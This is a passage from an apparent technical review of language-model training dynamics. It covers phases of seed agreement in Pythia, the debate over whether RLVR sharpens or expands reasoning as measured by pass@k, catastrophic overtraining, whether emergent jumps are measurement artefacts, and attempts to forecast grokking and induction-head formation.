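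2. From about step 16 to 256, the seeds converged sharply as their predictions approached the overall token frequencies.
3. From about step 256 to 2,000, they diverged sharply as they began to use context.
4. From about step 2,000 onwards, the larger models slowly converged again. The smallest hardly did, and finished about as far apart as they had started.

The models can improve while their predictions diverge. Suppose there are four tokens, and the right answer is A half the time and B the other half. Two models that give each token a probability of 0.25 each have a loss of 1.39, and the divergence between them is zero. Suppose one then moves to 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, the other does the reverse, and both give 0.1 to each remaining token. The loss of each falls to 1.06, while their divergence rises to 0.44.

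The later convergence was also limited to certain tokens. Predictions from different seeds became similar for frequent words and for function words such as "the" and "of", but for rare tokens they ended up further apart than at the start, when all predictions were nearly uniform.

Chang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their own five runs, using a different measure of agreement, the correlation between the runs' losses on individual tokens. Agreement was highest almost exactly when the models matched token frequencies, fell to a low point as they approached the 5-gram model, and then rose for the rest of training. The pattern therefore appears in models other than Pythia and with more than one way of comparing predictions.

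The timing varies between training runs. Chang and colleagues' models were closest to the unigram model after about 33 million tokens, while Pythia reached the same point after about 540 million, at around step 256. Batch size and learning rate probably account for much of this sixteenfold difference, so two runs can be at different stages after the same number of steps or tokens.

When seeds converge and diverge also depends on the behaviour being compared. Trott tracked the choice between "I gave him the ball" and "I gave the ball to him" in Pythia. The seeds' preferences converged after roughly 0.5 to 1 billion tokens, or steps 240 to 480. By then, the general predictions measured by Fehlauer and colleagues had mostly begun to diverge. Agreement between the seeds' preferences later dipped too, and in larger models the preferences converged again.

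### Changes inside a model after its scores level off

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) looks for changes in the concepts a model represents. It uses a crosscoder, a second network that learns one shared set of features to reconstruct the activations of several checkpoints. Researchers can then see which features appear in only one checkpoint and which persist.

The paper compares checkpoints of Pythia-1B at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Many early features responded to particular tokens, while later ones responded to grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. Low-level features tended to fade and grammatical ones to strengthen, even after accuracy had levelled off. A plateau in a test score is therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped reorganising what it has learned.

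The three checkpoints cannot show whether the change was abrupt, since almost 99 per cent of the interval they cover lies between the second and the third. The crosscoder also worked less well when the checkpoints were further apart in training, as more of its features never became active and its reconstructions were somewhat less accurate.

### Which dates in Pythia agree?

Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, compared the direction of each weight's latest change with that of its net change over the next five checkpoints, which were 1,000 steps apart. If the weights moved at random, the two directions would match half the time. For the large weight matrices of Pythia-70M, agreement soon fell below half, so these weights tended to reverse direction, as expected if they were moving from side to side across a valley in the loss.

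In the matrices that compute queries, keys and values, agreement began to rise near step 50,000 and peaked near step 75,000. Earlier in the run, recent updates to whole attention heads also helped predict the next updates, but this had largely stopped by about step 20,000.

The table lists these dates alongside the earlier ones. Pythia's learning rate rises during the first 1 per cent of the run, so warmup ends near step 1,430.

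| Step | Tokens | What changes | Pythia models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 34 million | seeds begin to converge | 14M to 410M | Fehlauer and colleagues |
| 256 | 540 million | predictions match token frequencies; seeds begin to diverge | 14M to 410M | Fehlauer and colleagues |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | representations begin to separate word senses | several sizes | Trott |
| **1,430** | **3 billion** | **warmup ends** | **all** | **training schedule** |
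| around the end of warmup | about 3 billion | collapse gives way to expansion | 160M to 12B | Li and colleagues |
| 2,000 | 4.2 billion | seeds slowly reconverge; in-context learning improves | 14M to 410M | Fehlauer and colleagues |
| 20,000 | 42 billion | updates to whole attention heads become less predictable | 70M | Wang, Tang and Qi |
| 50,000 | 105 billion | smoothed training loss reaches its minimum; attention weights begin to move more consistently | 70M | Wang, Tang and Qi |
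| 75,000 | 157 billion | consistency of attention weight movement peaks | 70M | Wang, Tang and Qi |

The early dates are approximate. Fehlauer and colleagues used checkpoints at powers of two and then at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on, so each of their boundaries could be off by nearly a factor of two.

Warmup is a good explanation for the first boundary. At step 16, the learning rate is about 1 per cent of its maximum. The rates of the first 16 steps add up to less than a tenth of the maximum rate, so the weights can have moved very little. Fehlauer and colleagues also suggest this explanation, and warn that warmup may distort the other early phases.

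Warmup surely affects when the boundary at step 256 occurs, because the learning rates up to that step add up to only about 23 steps at the full rate. It is less likely to explain why the models go through a stage of matching token frequencies at all, since the same order of learning appears in other runs and in the statistics that image classifiers learn.

The geometric phases do not seem to coincide with the phases of agreement between seeds. If they did, representations would collapse while all seeds predict token frequencies, and expand as the seeds begin to use context in different ways. But the seeds diverge from about step 256, and if the collapse lasts as long as warmup, it continues for more than a thousand steps after that. The two measurements may therefore follow different processes, even though both change direction early in the run.

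Near the end of warmup, the representations expand, in-context learning improves and the seeds begin to reconverge. Pythia has no public checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so the saved weights cannot show which change comes first or whether any of them happens before warmup ends.

Warmup is unlikely to have caused the improvement in in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues' models showed a similar jump without any scheduled change in training, at token counts that correspond to steps 1,200 to 2,400 in Pythia. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may also stabilise training and so make runs with different random seeds more similar again, but their only evidence is that the heads form at the same time as the runs reconverge.

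Warmup ended too early to directly explain the boundaries from step 20,000 onwards. These boundaries also match no other dated change in the table, and the detailed account of them comes from a single small model. The loss minimum and the change in the attention weights occur close together in time, but Wang, Tang and Qi caution that this does not show that either caused the other.

Retraining the models with a warmup ten times longer would help explain the boundary at step 2,000. If the boundary depends on the amount of text the model has read, it should stay near step 2,000. If it depends on the sum of the learning rates so far, it should move to about step 6,100. If the end of warmup triggers it, it should move to about step 14,300.

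## Phases in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The learning rate changes during pretraining, but the objective, predicting the next token, stays the same. After pretraining, developers change the objective, usually in three steps.

1. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. The loss is the same as in pretraining but covers only the tokens of the response.
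2. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), scores a response $y$ by $r(y) = \beta \ln(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, where $\pi$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference copy and $\beta$ is a constant. It minimises $-\ln \sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the other.
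3. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers to problems in mathematics or programming, and a program checks them.

GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm, samples several answers to each problem. An answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, the rewards are all the same and the model has no difference to learn from.

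### The variety of answers

In reinforcement learning, "exploration" literally means the variety of answers a model tries. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) points out that in RLVR, unlike in supervised fine-tuning, the model generates all its own training data. A solution it never samples therefore cannot earn a reward.

Policy entropy is one measure of variety in a model's output. The policy is the set of probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. The entropy at each position is $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, and researchers average it over positions. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39, while probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17.

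Another measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving the problem within $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose a model solves each of two problems with probability 0.1, and training raises this to 0.9 for one but lowers it to 0.001 for the other.

| Attempts $k$ | pass@k before | pass@k after |
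|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 4 | 34% | 50% |
| 16 | 81% | 51% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 53% |

The trained model is much better with one attempt and much worse with 64.

Li and colleagues found a similar crossover in Tülu 3.1, a model built from Llama-3.1-8B with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR. Its effective rank rose steadily during the first two steps and fell steadily during RLVR. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model did better on the AMC-23 mathematics problems than it had before RLVR when given 16 attempts per problem, but worse when given 256. Checkpoints from partway through RLVR also did better than the 2,400-step model with 256 attempts. Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model search for answers. But rank and variety fell together in a single training sequence, so either could be a side effect of the other or of the training objective.

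### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem (small $k$), but the original models overtook them as $k$ increased. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell.

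Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR only makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, an effect known as sharpening. They checked that lucky guesses did not explain the result. The base model produced at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Their method can also detect a gain in ability, since pass@k rose at every $k$ they tested when a model learned from solutions written by a stronger one.

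Lower entropy explains only part of the narrowing. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

Their evidence that the base model already contains the trained model's solutions is weaker. The base model gave these solutions fairly high probabilities per token, but this test covered only two problems. A language model also gives every possible answer some probability, so whether the base model already has an ability depends on how many attempts one allows.

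*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) points out that if the sharpening view is right, better sampling from the base model could match the gains, and the gains would level off at the limits of pretraining. *What Broke & Why* (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on 30 problems and found that pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. It calls this evidence for sharpening decisive, but the fall in pass@64 means the model solved 19 problems instead of 20, which is too small a difference to settle much.

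Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer a stronger reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, arguing that a fall in total pass@256 can hide new abilities. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts and its true success rate is 1/8, it is almost certain to solve the problem within 256 attempts. More training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it can still make the model's answers less varied. One success in eight could be luck, and if the true rate is 0.01, pass@256 is only about 92 per cent. Their later calculation allows for this uncertainty and still assigns 97 per cent of the potential gain to problems with no success in eight attempts.

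In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved.

Those newly solved problems are uncertain evidence of learning. A model that solves a problem in 0.1 per cent of attempts has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row, so a second set of attempts would solve some of these problems without any training. An experiment by Chen and colleagues avoids this selection effect. They updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult test sets. These updates only make wrong answers less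 likely, which shifts probability to answers the model has rarely tried. Standard GRPO could not do this, because it gets no training signal when every attempt in a group fails.

The result is evidence against a fixed ceiling, but the gains are uneven. The method that Chen and colleagues built on this idea beat the base model's pass@256 by 0.4 points on one test set and 0.2 on another, and tied on a third. On the AIME 2025 competition, pass@256 rose from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, a gain of three problems out of 30. All the experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters and one training set.

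*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) takes a position between the two sides. It argues that RLVR without outside help can only strengthen, preserve or lose what the base model samples. It also argues that sharpening helps on easy problems, but that training on problems at the edge of the model's ability needs to preserve the variety of its samples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

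### Shrinking, then expanding?

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, try to reconcile the two sides by arguing that each describes a different stage of a run. In their account, the model first exploits answers it already favours, which narrows its abilities. Once it is nearly certain to give those answers, it begins to explore better ones.

Their argument concerns the logit $z_v$ of one possible choice $v$. If the advantage is the reward minus the average reward $\bar r$, their formula for the expected change in the logit simplifies to

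$$\Delta z_v = \eta\,\pi_v\,(r_v - \bar r)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\pi_v$ the probability of the choice and $r_v$ its reward. The factor $\pi_v$ means that a rare choice changes slowly even if it is excellent. Suppose there are three ways to begin a solution. One is familiar and leads to a right answer half the time, one is rare and always works, and one never works.

| First step | Average reward | Early probability | Early change in logit | Late probability | Late change in logit |
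|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| familiar | 0.5 | 0.49 | +0.115 | 0.95 | −0.014 |
| rare | 1 | 0.02 | +0.015 | 0.04 | +0.019 |
| useless | 0 | 0.49 | −0.130 | 0.01 | −0.005 |

The changes are in units of $\eta$. Early on, the average reward is 0.265, so the familiar step does better than average and gains the most. Once the familiar step has displaced the useless one, the average is 0.515, so the familiar step does slightly worse than average and probability moves to the rare step.

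This reversal requires unequal rewards. Two complete answers that are both correct receive the same reward, so the more common one gains probability faster. The model also has to sample the rare step. If the step has a probability of 0.02, about 15 per cent of groups of eight answers contain it, but at 0.0001 fewer than one group in a thousand does. The exploration stage could therefore be too slow to matter in practice.

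Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same kind of problems as Chen and colleagues. With standard GRPO, entropy on the test problems fell sharply and did not rise again. It fell and then rose with GSPO, a variant that weights whole answers instead of single tokens, and with versions that learn only from below-average answers. One of these raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 46.7 to 66.7 per cent, or from 14 problems to 20. This score is more useful evidence than the rise in entropy, which alone would not show new ability.

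The two groups' results also show how fragile such scores are. Yao and colleagues found no change in pass@256 on AIME 2025 after GRPO, whereas Chen and colleagues found a fall from 53.3 to 46.7. That fall is two problems out of 30, and the two papers' scores for the same base model differ by just as much. Scoring rules may explain the difference between the papers, since Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any of a response's answer boxes and report that this raised the base model's scores.

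Liu and co-authors, whom Yao and colleagues cite, attribute earlier negative results to stopping training after a few hundred steps. But after 2,400 steps, Tülu 3.1 still did worse than its starting point when both were allowed 256 attempts. Longer training alone is evidently not enough to produce a widening stage, though it may be necessary.

### Execution before planning

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, divide a training run into phases according to which skill limits progress. They separate "planning" phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", from "execution", which is everything else, including calculation. To find planning phrases, they group phrases of three to five words by meaning and keep the groups that appear in the most solutions.

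Wang and colleagues followed eight text and vision-language models. Typically, the models' confidence in execution tokens rose quickly and then levelled off. The variety of planning phrases kept growing, along with accuracy and answer length. They conclude that reliable execution comes first and that better planning then drives progress. However, the phases overlap, and the execution phase was short or absent in some stronger models.

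Their measurements also explain how entropy can fall while a model tries more strategies. Most tokens carry out steps rather than plan them, so average entropy can fall as the model becomes more confident in its arithmetic, even if its planning becomes more varied. However, more varied planning phrases may not mean more varied plans, and longer answers have more room for both. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues gave planning tokens more weight during training. This improved on standard methods, as expected if planning is the bottleneck.

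The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a related pattern in which answers get shorter and then longer, but it calls the finer dynamics largely unexplored. The order may not carry over to agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. According to *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), entropy in language model training often collapses early and stays low, whereas in agent training it repeatedly surges.

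### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

Longer pretraining can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. The base model kept improving with more pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens scored lower than the one at 2.3 trillion, by up to 3 per cent on instruction following and about 2 per cent on ARC, a set of science questions. They call this "catastrophic overtraining". They did not find it in OLMo-7B up to 3 trillion tokens.

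They argue that this happens because longer pretraining makes the weights more sensitive to change. In small models trained on 4 to 128 billion tokens, adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did more damage the longer the model had been pretrained. Eventually the extra damage outweighed the improvement in the base model. An overtrained model loses old abilities too easily, whereas a network past a critical period has trouble changing.

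Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, express the damage through curvature. If fine-tuning moves the weights by $\Delta$, the pretraining loss rises by roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature in the direction of the move. Suppose longer pretraining lowers the base loss by 0.05 but doubles $\kappa$, so that the same move costs 0.20 instead of 0.10. The fine-tuned model is then worse by 0.05.

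Catastrophic overtraining may be caused more by the learning-rate schedule than by the number of tokens. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue that decaying the learning rate raises sharpness. This would fit the edge of stability, where a lower rate permits sharper curvature, though they note that nobody has proved that language models follow that rule. Springer and colleagues' OLMo-1B checkpoints came from one run with a falling rate, so token count and learning rate changed together. In their small models, the rate always fell to zero, so the final rate was the same, but longer runs also spent more steps at low rates.

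Experiments suggest that the learning-rate schedule affects how much a model forgets during fine-tuning. In Watts and colleagues' 60-million-parameter models, shorter decay reduced forgetting for a given amount of learning. Decaying over the last 5 per cent of training reduced it most, while decaying over the last 20 per cent gave the lowest pretraining loss. Higher peak learning rates also reduced forgetting. So did an optimiser that explicitly seeks flat regions of the loss surface, which cut the rise in pretraining loss after fine-tuning on code from 0.5 to 0.1. The fine-tuning learning rate matters too. Rofin and colleagues found that four 1-billion-parameter models lost more general ability when it was higher, even when they reached the same fine-tuning loss. Catastrophic overtraining is therefore not an inevitable last phase of pretraining.

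### A further cycle or a change of objective?

Effective rank rises and then falls across the three steps after pretraining, much as it does after warmup in pretraining. In Tülu 3.1, however, the direction changed when the developers switched from DPO to RLVR, whereas in pretraining it changed under a constant objective, so the model may not be repeating the same cycle. Li and colleagues link the rise during DPO to its objective, which resembles a type of image training that also raises effective rank.

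The loss of variety can also occur without an earlier expansion. Yue and colleagues' mathematics models went straight from pretraining to RLVR but still fell behind at large $k$. A different reward objective can also change the result. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GRPO pushed a small model's success rates on individual problems towards 0 or 1, while the proposed method kept them spread out. The change of objective is therefore the simpler explanation for the narrowing, though measuring effective rank under both methods would test it more directly.

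The stages that Wang and colleagues describe are better candidates for phases of learning because the objective stays the same throughout. They also reverse the order in the loose description of training, since the model consolidates its execution skills before it explores new plans.

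## Whether the jumps are real and can be forecast

Claims about phases depend on the choice of measurement, just as claims about reinforcement learning depend on the number of attempts. A score, a time axis or an average can make a steady change look sudden or hide a sudden one. Forecasting a claimed jump is a harder test of whether it is real, and a few researchers have tried it.

### All-or-nothing scores

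Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as right only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its score is $p^{10}$.

| Accuracy per token | Chance of ten right in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.65 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |

Accuracy per token rises by 0.15 with each row, but the last step adds about forty times as much to the score as the first. Schaeffer and co-authors (2023) made this kind of argument against "emergent abilities", skills that language models seem to gain suddenly above a certain size. In their view, many of these jumps come from scores that give no credit for a partly right answer. Under a continuous score, such as the number of tokens that need correcting, the same models improve gradually.

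A jump in an all-or-nothing score can still matter in practice. Someone who needs a ten-digit number copied correctly can't use a copy with one wrong digit. But the score can jump without any sudden change inside the network.

Du and co-authors (2024) replied that some jumps remain even with continuous scores. They compared models of several sizes, including checkpoints from partway through training, by pretraining loss. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value, then improved.

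However, a curve that bends sharply when plotted against the loss can be gradual in time, because the loss falls very slowly late in a run. At the rate Mircea and colleagues fitted to the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, a run must be made 2.4 times as long for the loss to fall from 2.2 to 2.1. A skill that developed entirely within that range would take more than half of the training up to that point.

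Schaeffer and co-authors' argument does not explain away the best-studied jumps in training. In grokking the test loss drops, not just the accuracy, and Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as a difference between two losses. Neither is all-or-nothing. But a continuous quantity can also turn a steady change into a steep one. Suppose an attention head has to pick one token out of 100, and the match between its query and that token's key, $z$, rises steadily while the other 99 matches stay at zero. The attention weight on the right token is

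$$\frac{e^{z}}{e^{z} + 99}$$

which is 0.07 at $z = 2$, 0.36 at $z = 4$ and 0.80 at $z = 6$. Here the steep part belongs to the network, since the rest of the model receives the attention weight and not $z$. Its behaviour really does change quickly, even though the quantity it is learning does not. Modular addition gave a similar mixed answer, with a restricted loss that fell fairly smoothly long before the test loss dropped.

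### Jumps over model size and over training time

The dispute about emergent abilities began with plots of scores against model size. Each point is a different network, so these plots cannot show whether any network changed suddenly during training.

*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) reports a case where both kinds of jump appear in the same models. The models had to infer from a few examples in the prompt which label goes with which kind of item. Dong treated a Pythia model as having acquired the skill at the step when its score first passed 0.5.

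| Pythia model | Step at which the skill appears |
|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | not within 143,000 steps |
| 160 million | about 12,400 |
| 410 million | 3,933 |
| 1 billion | 3,822 |

At step 5,000, the jump lies between the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, but by the end of training it lies between those with 70 and 160 million. The size at which an ability "emerges" therefore depends on how long the models have trained. The two largest models also acquired the skill at almost the same step, so at that scale adding parameters had stopped making models learn it much earlier.

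### Linear and logarithmic time

A change between steps 500 and 5,000 of a 143,000-step run looks abrupt on a linear time axis, where it takes up about 3 per cent of the length. It looks more gradual on a logarithmic axis, where it takes up about 19 per cent if the axis starts at step 1 and 32 per cent if it starts at step 100. A late change looks more abrupt on the logarithmic axis. One that lasts from step 50,000 to step 100,000 takes up 35 per cent of the linear axis but only 6 per cent of a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1.

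Calling a change "abrupt" therefore means little without stating the axis. Giving the steps at which the change is 10 and 90 per cent complete is more informative, because a reader can then work out both the difference and the ratio. Training can also be plotted against quantities other than steps, such as the sum of the learning rates, which would compress any phases that fall within warmup.

Checkpoint spacing adds to the problem, because a change that takes 200 steps and one that takes 900 can look the same if both fall between two of Pythia's later checkpoints.

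### Jumps hidden in an average loss

Suppose a skill matters for 1 per cent of tokens, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens from 3 to 1. The average loss then falls by 0.02, which is easy to miss on a curve that is already falling. The change disappears from the average if losses on other tokens rise enough to offset it, and Mircea and colleagues found a great deal of this cancellation.

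Kangaslahti and co-authors looked for such hidden breakthroughs by splitting up the loss. Sorting the examples by hand would require knowing the skills in advance, so their method sorts them by how their losses change. In outline, when an update moves the weights by $\Delta w$, the loss on example $i$ changes by about

$$\Delta \ell_i \approx \sum_j \big(\nabla \ell_i \cdot b_j\big)\big(b_j \cdot \Delta w\big)$$

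where the $b_j$ are perpendicular directions of length one in the space of weights. Each term is the part of the change that comes from movement along one direction. Adding up these terms over the run gives every example a separate curve for each direction, and a clustering algorithm groups examples with similar curves. Splitting by direction helps when an example needs two skills. A sum such as 47 + 38 requires both adding digits and carrying, and a network may learn these at different times.

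In tests on arithmetic and ordinary language, the groups corresponded to recognisable skills. The groups' losses dropped at different times, while the total loss curve stayed smooth.

Grouping examples by the shape of their curves can also produce a spurious breakthrough. If 10,000 unrelated examples each had one sudden drop in loss at a random time, about 100 of them would drop within any given 1 per cent of the run. An algorithm that grouped these would find a sharp joint improvement, although the examples have nothing else in common. The result is therefore important because the groups made sense, not because their curves were steep. A good safeguard would be to describe each group in words, find new examples that fit the description and check that their loss drops at the same time as the group's.

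### How jumps can add up to a smooth curve

The total loss of a language model falls roughly as a power of training time over long stretches. Michaud and co-authors (2023) showed how this could happen even if the model learned every skill in a single jump. Suppose the $k$-th most common skill matters for a share of tokens proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and lacking a skill costs the same amount of loss wherever it matters. After the model has learned the $n$ most common skills, the remaining loss is proportional to

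$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

If a skill takes a fixed number of encounters to learn, the $k$-th one arrives at a time $T$ proportional to $k^{\alpha+1}$. Putting these together gives

$$L \propto T^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the remaining loss falls by about 21 per cent each time the run doubles in length, and the individual jumps soon become too small to see.

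| Skill | Time at which it arrives | Share of remaining loss it removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 38% |
| 10th | 32 | 4.9% |
| 100th | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 1,000th | 31,600 | 0.05% |

This quantifies the objection that a model has many components, each with its own schedule, and few real stages. It also explains why the visible jumps tend to come early. The first few skills each account for a large part of the loss and are learned far apart, while later skills each account for little of it and are learned close together.

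The model cannot show that real networks learn in jumps, because the total would follow nearly the same power law if each skill improved gradually over a period proportional to its arrival time. A power law is therefore not evidence for jumps, and testing for them requires measuring skills separately.

### Seeds that fall into clusters

Averaging over runs causes a different problem. Zhao and co-authors, cited by Biderman and colleagues, found that near the threshold for an ability, runs that differ only in their random seed fall into clusters. Some acquire the ability and others do not, with few in between.

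Suppose every run ends with an accuracy of either 10 or 90 per cent, and a slightly larger model raises the share of successful runs from 45 to 55 per cent. The mean accuracy then rises from 46 to 54 per cent, although no run scores close to either figure, while the median jumps from 10 to 90 per cent. Only the odds of success have changed, but the improvement looks gradual in the mean and dramatic in the median.

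Averaging over runs can also hide jumps that happen at different times. If ten runs each jump from 0 to 1, the first at step 1,000, the second at step 2,000 and so on up to 10,000, their average climbs evenly over the whole period. Aligning the curves at their jumps before averaging would recover the shape of the jump, but aligning noisy curves where they cross a threshold will produce a small step there even if no run jumps.

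When material for the target skill made up only 0.5 per cent of the data in Dong's experiments with toy transformers, learning times varied so much between seeds that an average would be almost meaningless. Some seeds learned the skill after 3,800 to 6,900 steps and others after 83,000 to 159,000. One run formed the circuit and then lost it, and another had not formed it after 200,000 steps.

### What a forecast has to do

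Biderman and colleagues propose judging a science of training by three abilities, each harder than the one before. The first is to *predict* a property of a model before its run ends, and ideally before it begins. The second is to *intervene* when a run is heading toward an undesirable result. The third is to *design* a procedure that reliably gives a model properties chosen in advance. None of these guarantees that researchers understand training, because they could fit a curve to past runs, or find a good recipe by luck, without knowing why it works.

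Developers can already predict the final pretraining loss well from smaller runs, but particular abilities are much harder to predict. Biderman and colleagues give the memorisation of training text as an example of how prediction should be done. Researchers working with Pythia predicted that models would memorise text more readily if it came late in training. Their first experiments found no effect of order, but later groups confirmed the prediction with better methods. Nobody can yet forecast which sequences a large model will memorise, although partly trained copies of the model are a better guide than fully trained smaller models.

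By this standard, measures such as restricted loss are not forecasts, because computing them requires knowing the finished circuit. Varma and colleagues did predict ungrokking in advance, but they predicted the network's final state, not when a jump would happen.

### Early signs of grokking

Forecasting grokking could save a lot of computing time by showing which runs to stop early. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to predict from the first 400 steps whether a network would generalise by step 10,000. They trained transformers with about 400,000 parameters on modular addition and on combining permutations, using many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They removed the slow trend from the training loss and measured how strongly the rest oscillated.

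The map of oscillation strength over these settings resembled the map of final validation accuracy. In one of their runs, the network had memorised the training examples before step 300 but took about 7,000 steps to generalise, so a signal at step 400 would come thousands of steps before it generalised.

However, the learning rate and weight decay may affect both the oscillations and the outcome, so the oscillations would have to improve on a forecast made from those two settings alone. Notsawo and colleagues present their evidence as maps and scatter plots, which are a less demanding test than applying a fixed rule to new runs. They also say that either a positive or a negative correlation could be informative, so the theory did not predict the direction of the effect in advance. Because they count every network that generalises as one that groks, the signal concerns whether a network will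 generalise, not how long it will take.

Their own interventions suggest that strong oscillations are not necessary for generalisation. Clipping large gradients reduced the spikes in the loss and delayed generalisation, but did not prevent it. High learning rates made the loss oscillate more but did not necessarily lead to generalisation.

The amount of training data may better predict when a model will generalise. In experiments on modular addition, the time to generalise closely followed $a r^{-7.73} + b$, where $r$ is the share of the addition table used for training. Halving $r$ makes the first term about 200 times larger. The researchers used this curve to decide when to give up on a run. Fitting it requires finished runs on the same task, so it would not help with a new task.

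### Gaps between the directions of recent updates

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, tries to forecast jumps from the weight updates instead of the loss. The method takes a window of successive updates, often ten, and finds the main directions in which they move the weights. Each direction has a singular value that measures how much of the movement lies along it. Xu theorizes that phase transitions happen when a gap between neighbouring singular values closes or opens.

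Xu tested this on grokking in small transformers, using modular arithmetic, strings of matched brackets and commands to be translated into actions. In all 24 runs with weight decay, the gap between the second and third values shrank before the network grokked. On modular arithmetic with one operation per network, the gap shrank 40-fold on average. Only one of the 24 runs without weight decay grokked.

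Anyone who knew whether weight decay was on could have almost matched this seemingly near-perfect forecast without measuring a gap. The one exception is more useful, because that run grokked late without weight decay and its gap still shrank. The gap may therefore follow grokking itself, although one run is very little evidence.

The timing is also uncertain. Xu measured the shrinkage from an early step to the step where the network grokked, which someone watching a run would not know in advance. On the bracket and command tasks, the gap also shrank in runs that never grokked, but more slowly. An alarm would need a threshold for how fast the gap must shrink, set before looking at new runs.

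In a 51-million-parameter language model trained on simple stories, the loss changed before the gap when the window was 10, but the gap changed first when the window was 20. Xu takes the second result as a sign that longer windows make the gap a leading indicator. There may be a simpler reason. One of Xu's two definitions dates a window by its first step, so if the comparison used that definition, a longer window would include updates from further in the future.

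Xu also chose which gap to follow in the language models partly because it correlated best with the validation loss. Ten singular values give nine neighbouring pairs, so the best correlation will tend to look impressive even if the theory is wrong. Choosing the pair on one set of runs and testing it on another would remove this selection bias.

A more general result also gives reason to doubt that recent updates can reveal a coming jump. Wang and colleagues measured, in Pythia and image classifiers, the fraction $f$ of the length of the next weight change that lies outside the directions of recent ones. Any forecast that only recombines recent updates can have a cosine similarity with the true change of at most $\sqrt{1-f^2}$. If $f$ is 0.9, the limit is 0.44. Such a forecast would miss a jump that opens a new direction in the weights. Wang and colleagues describe their measure as a way of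 examining finished runs, not as a forecast.

### A rate law for induction heads

Dong's work comes closest to a dated forecast of a jump in language models. Dong treats the formation of a circuit like the formation of a crystal, which begins only when several particles happen to come together in the right way. The rate at which circuits form is

$$J = N\,\nu\,\sigma(c)\,e^{-\beta K} - D$$

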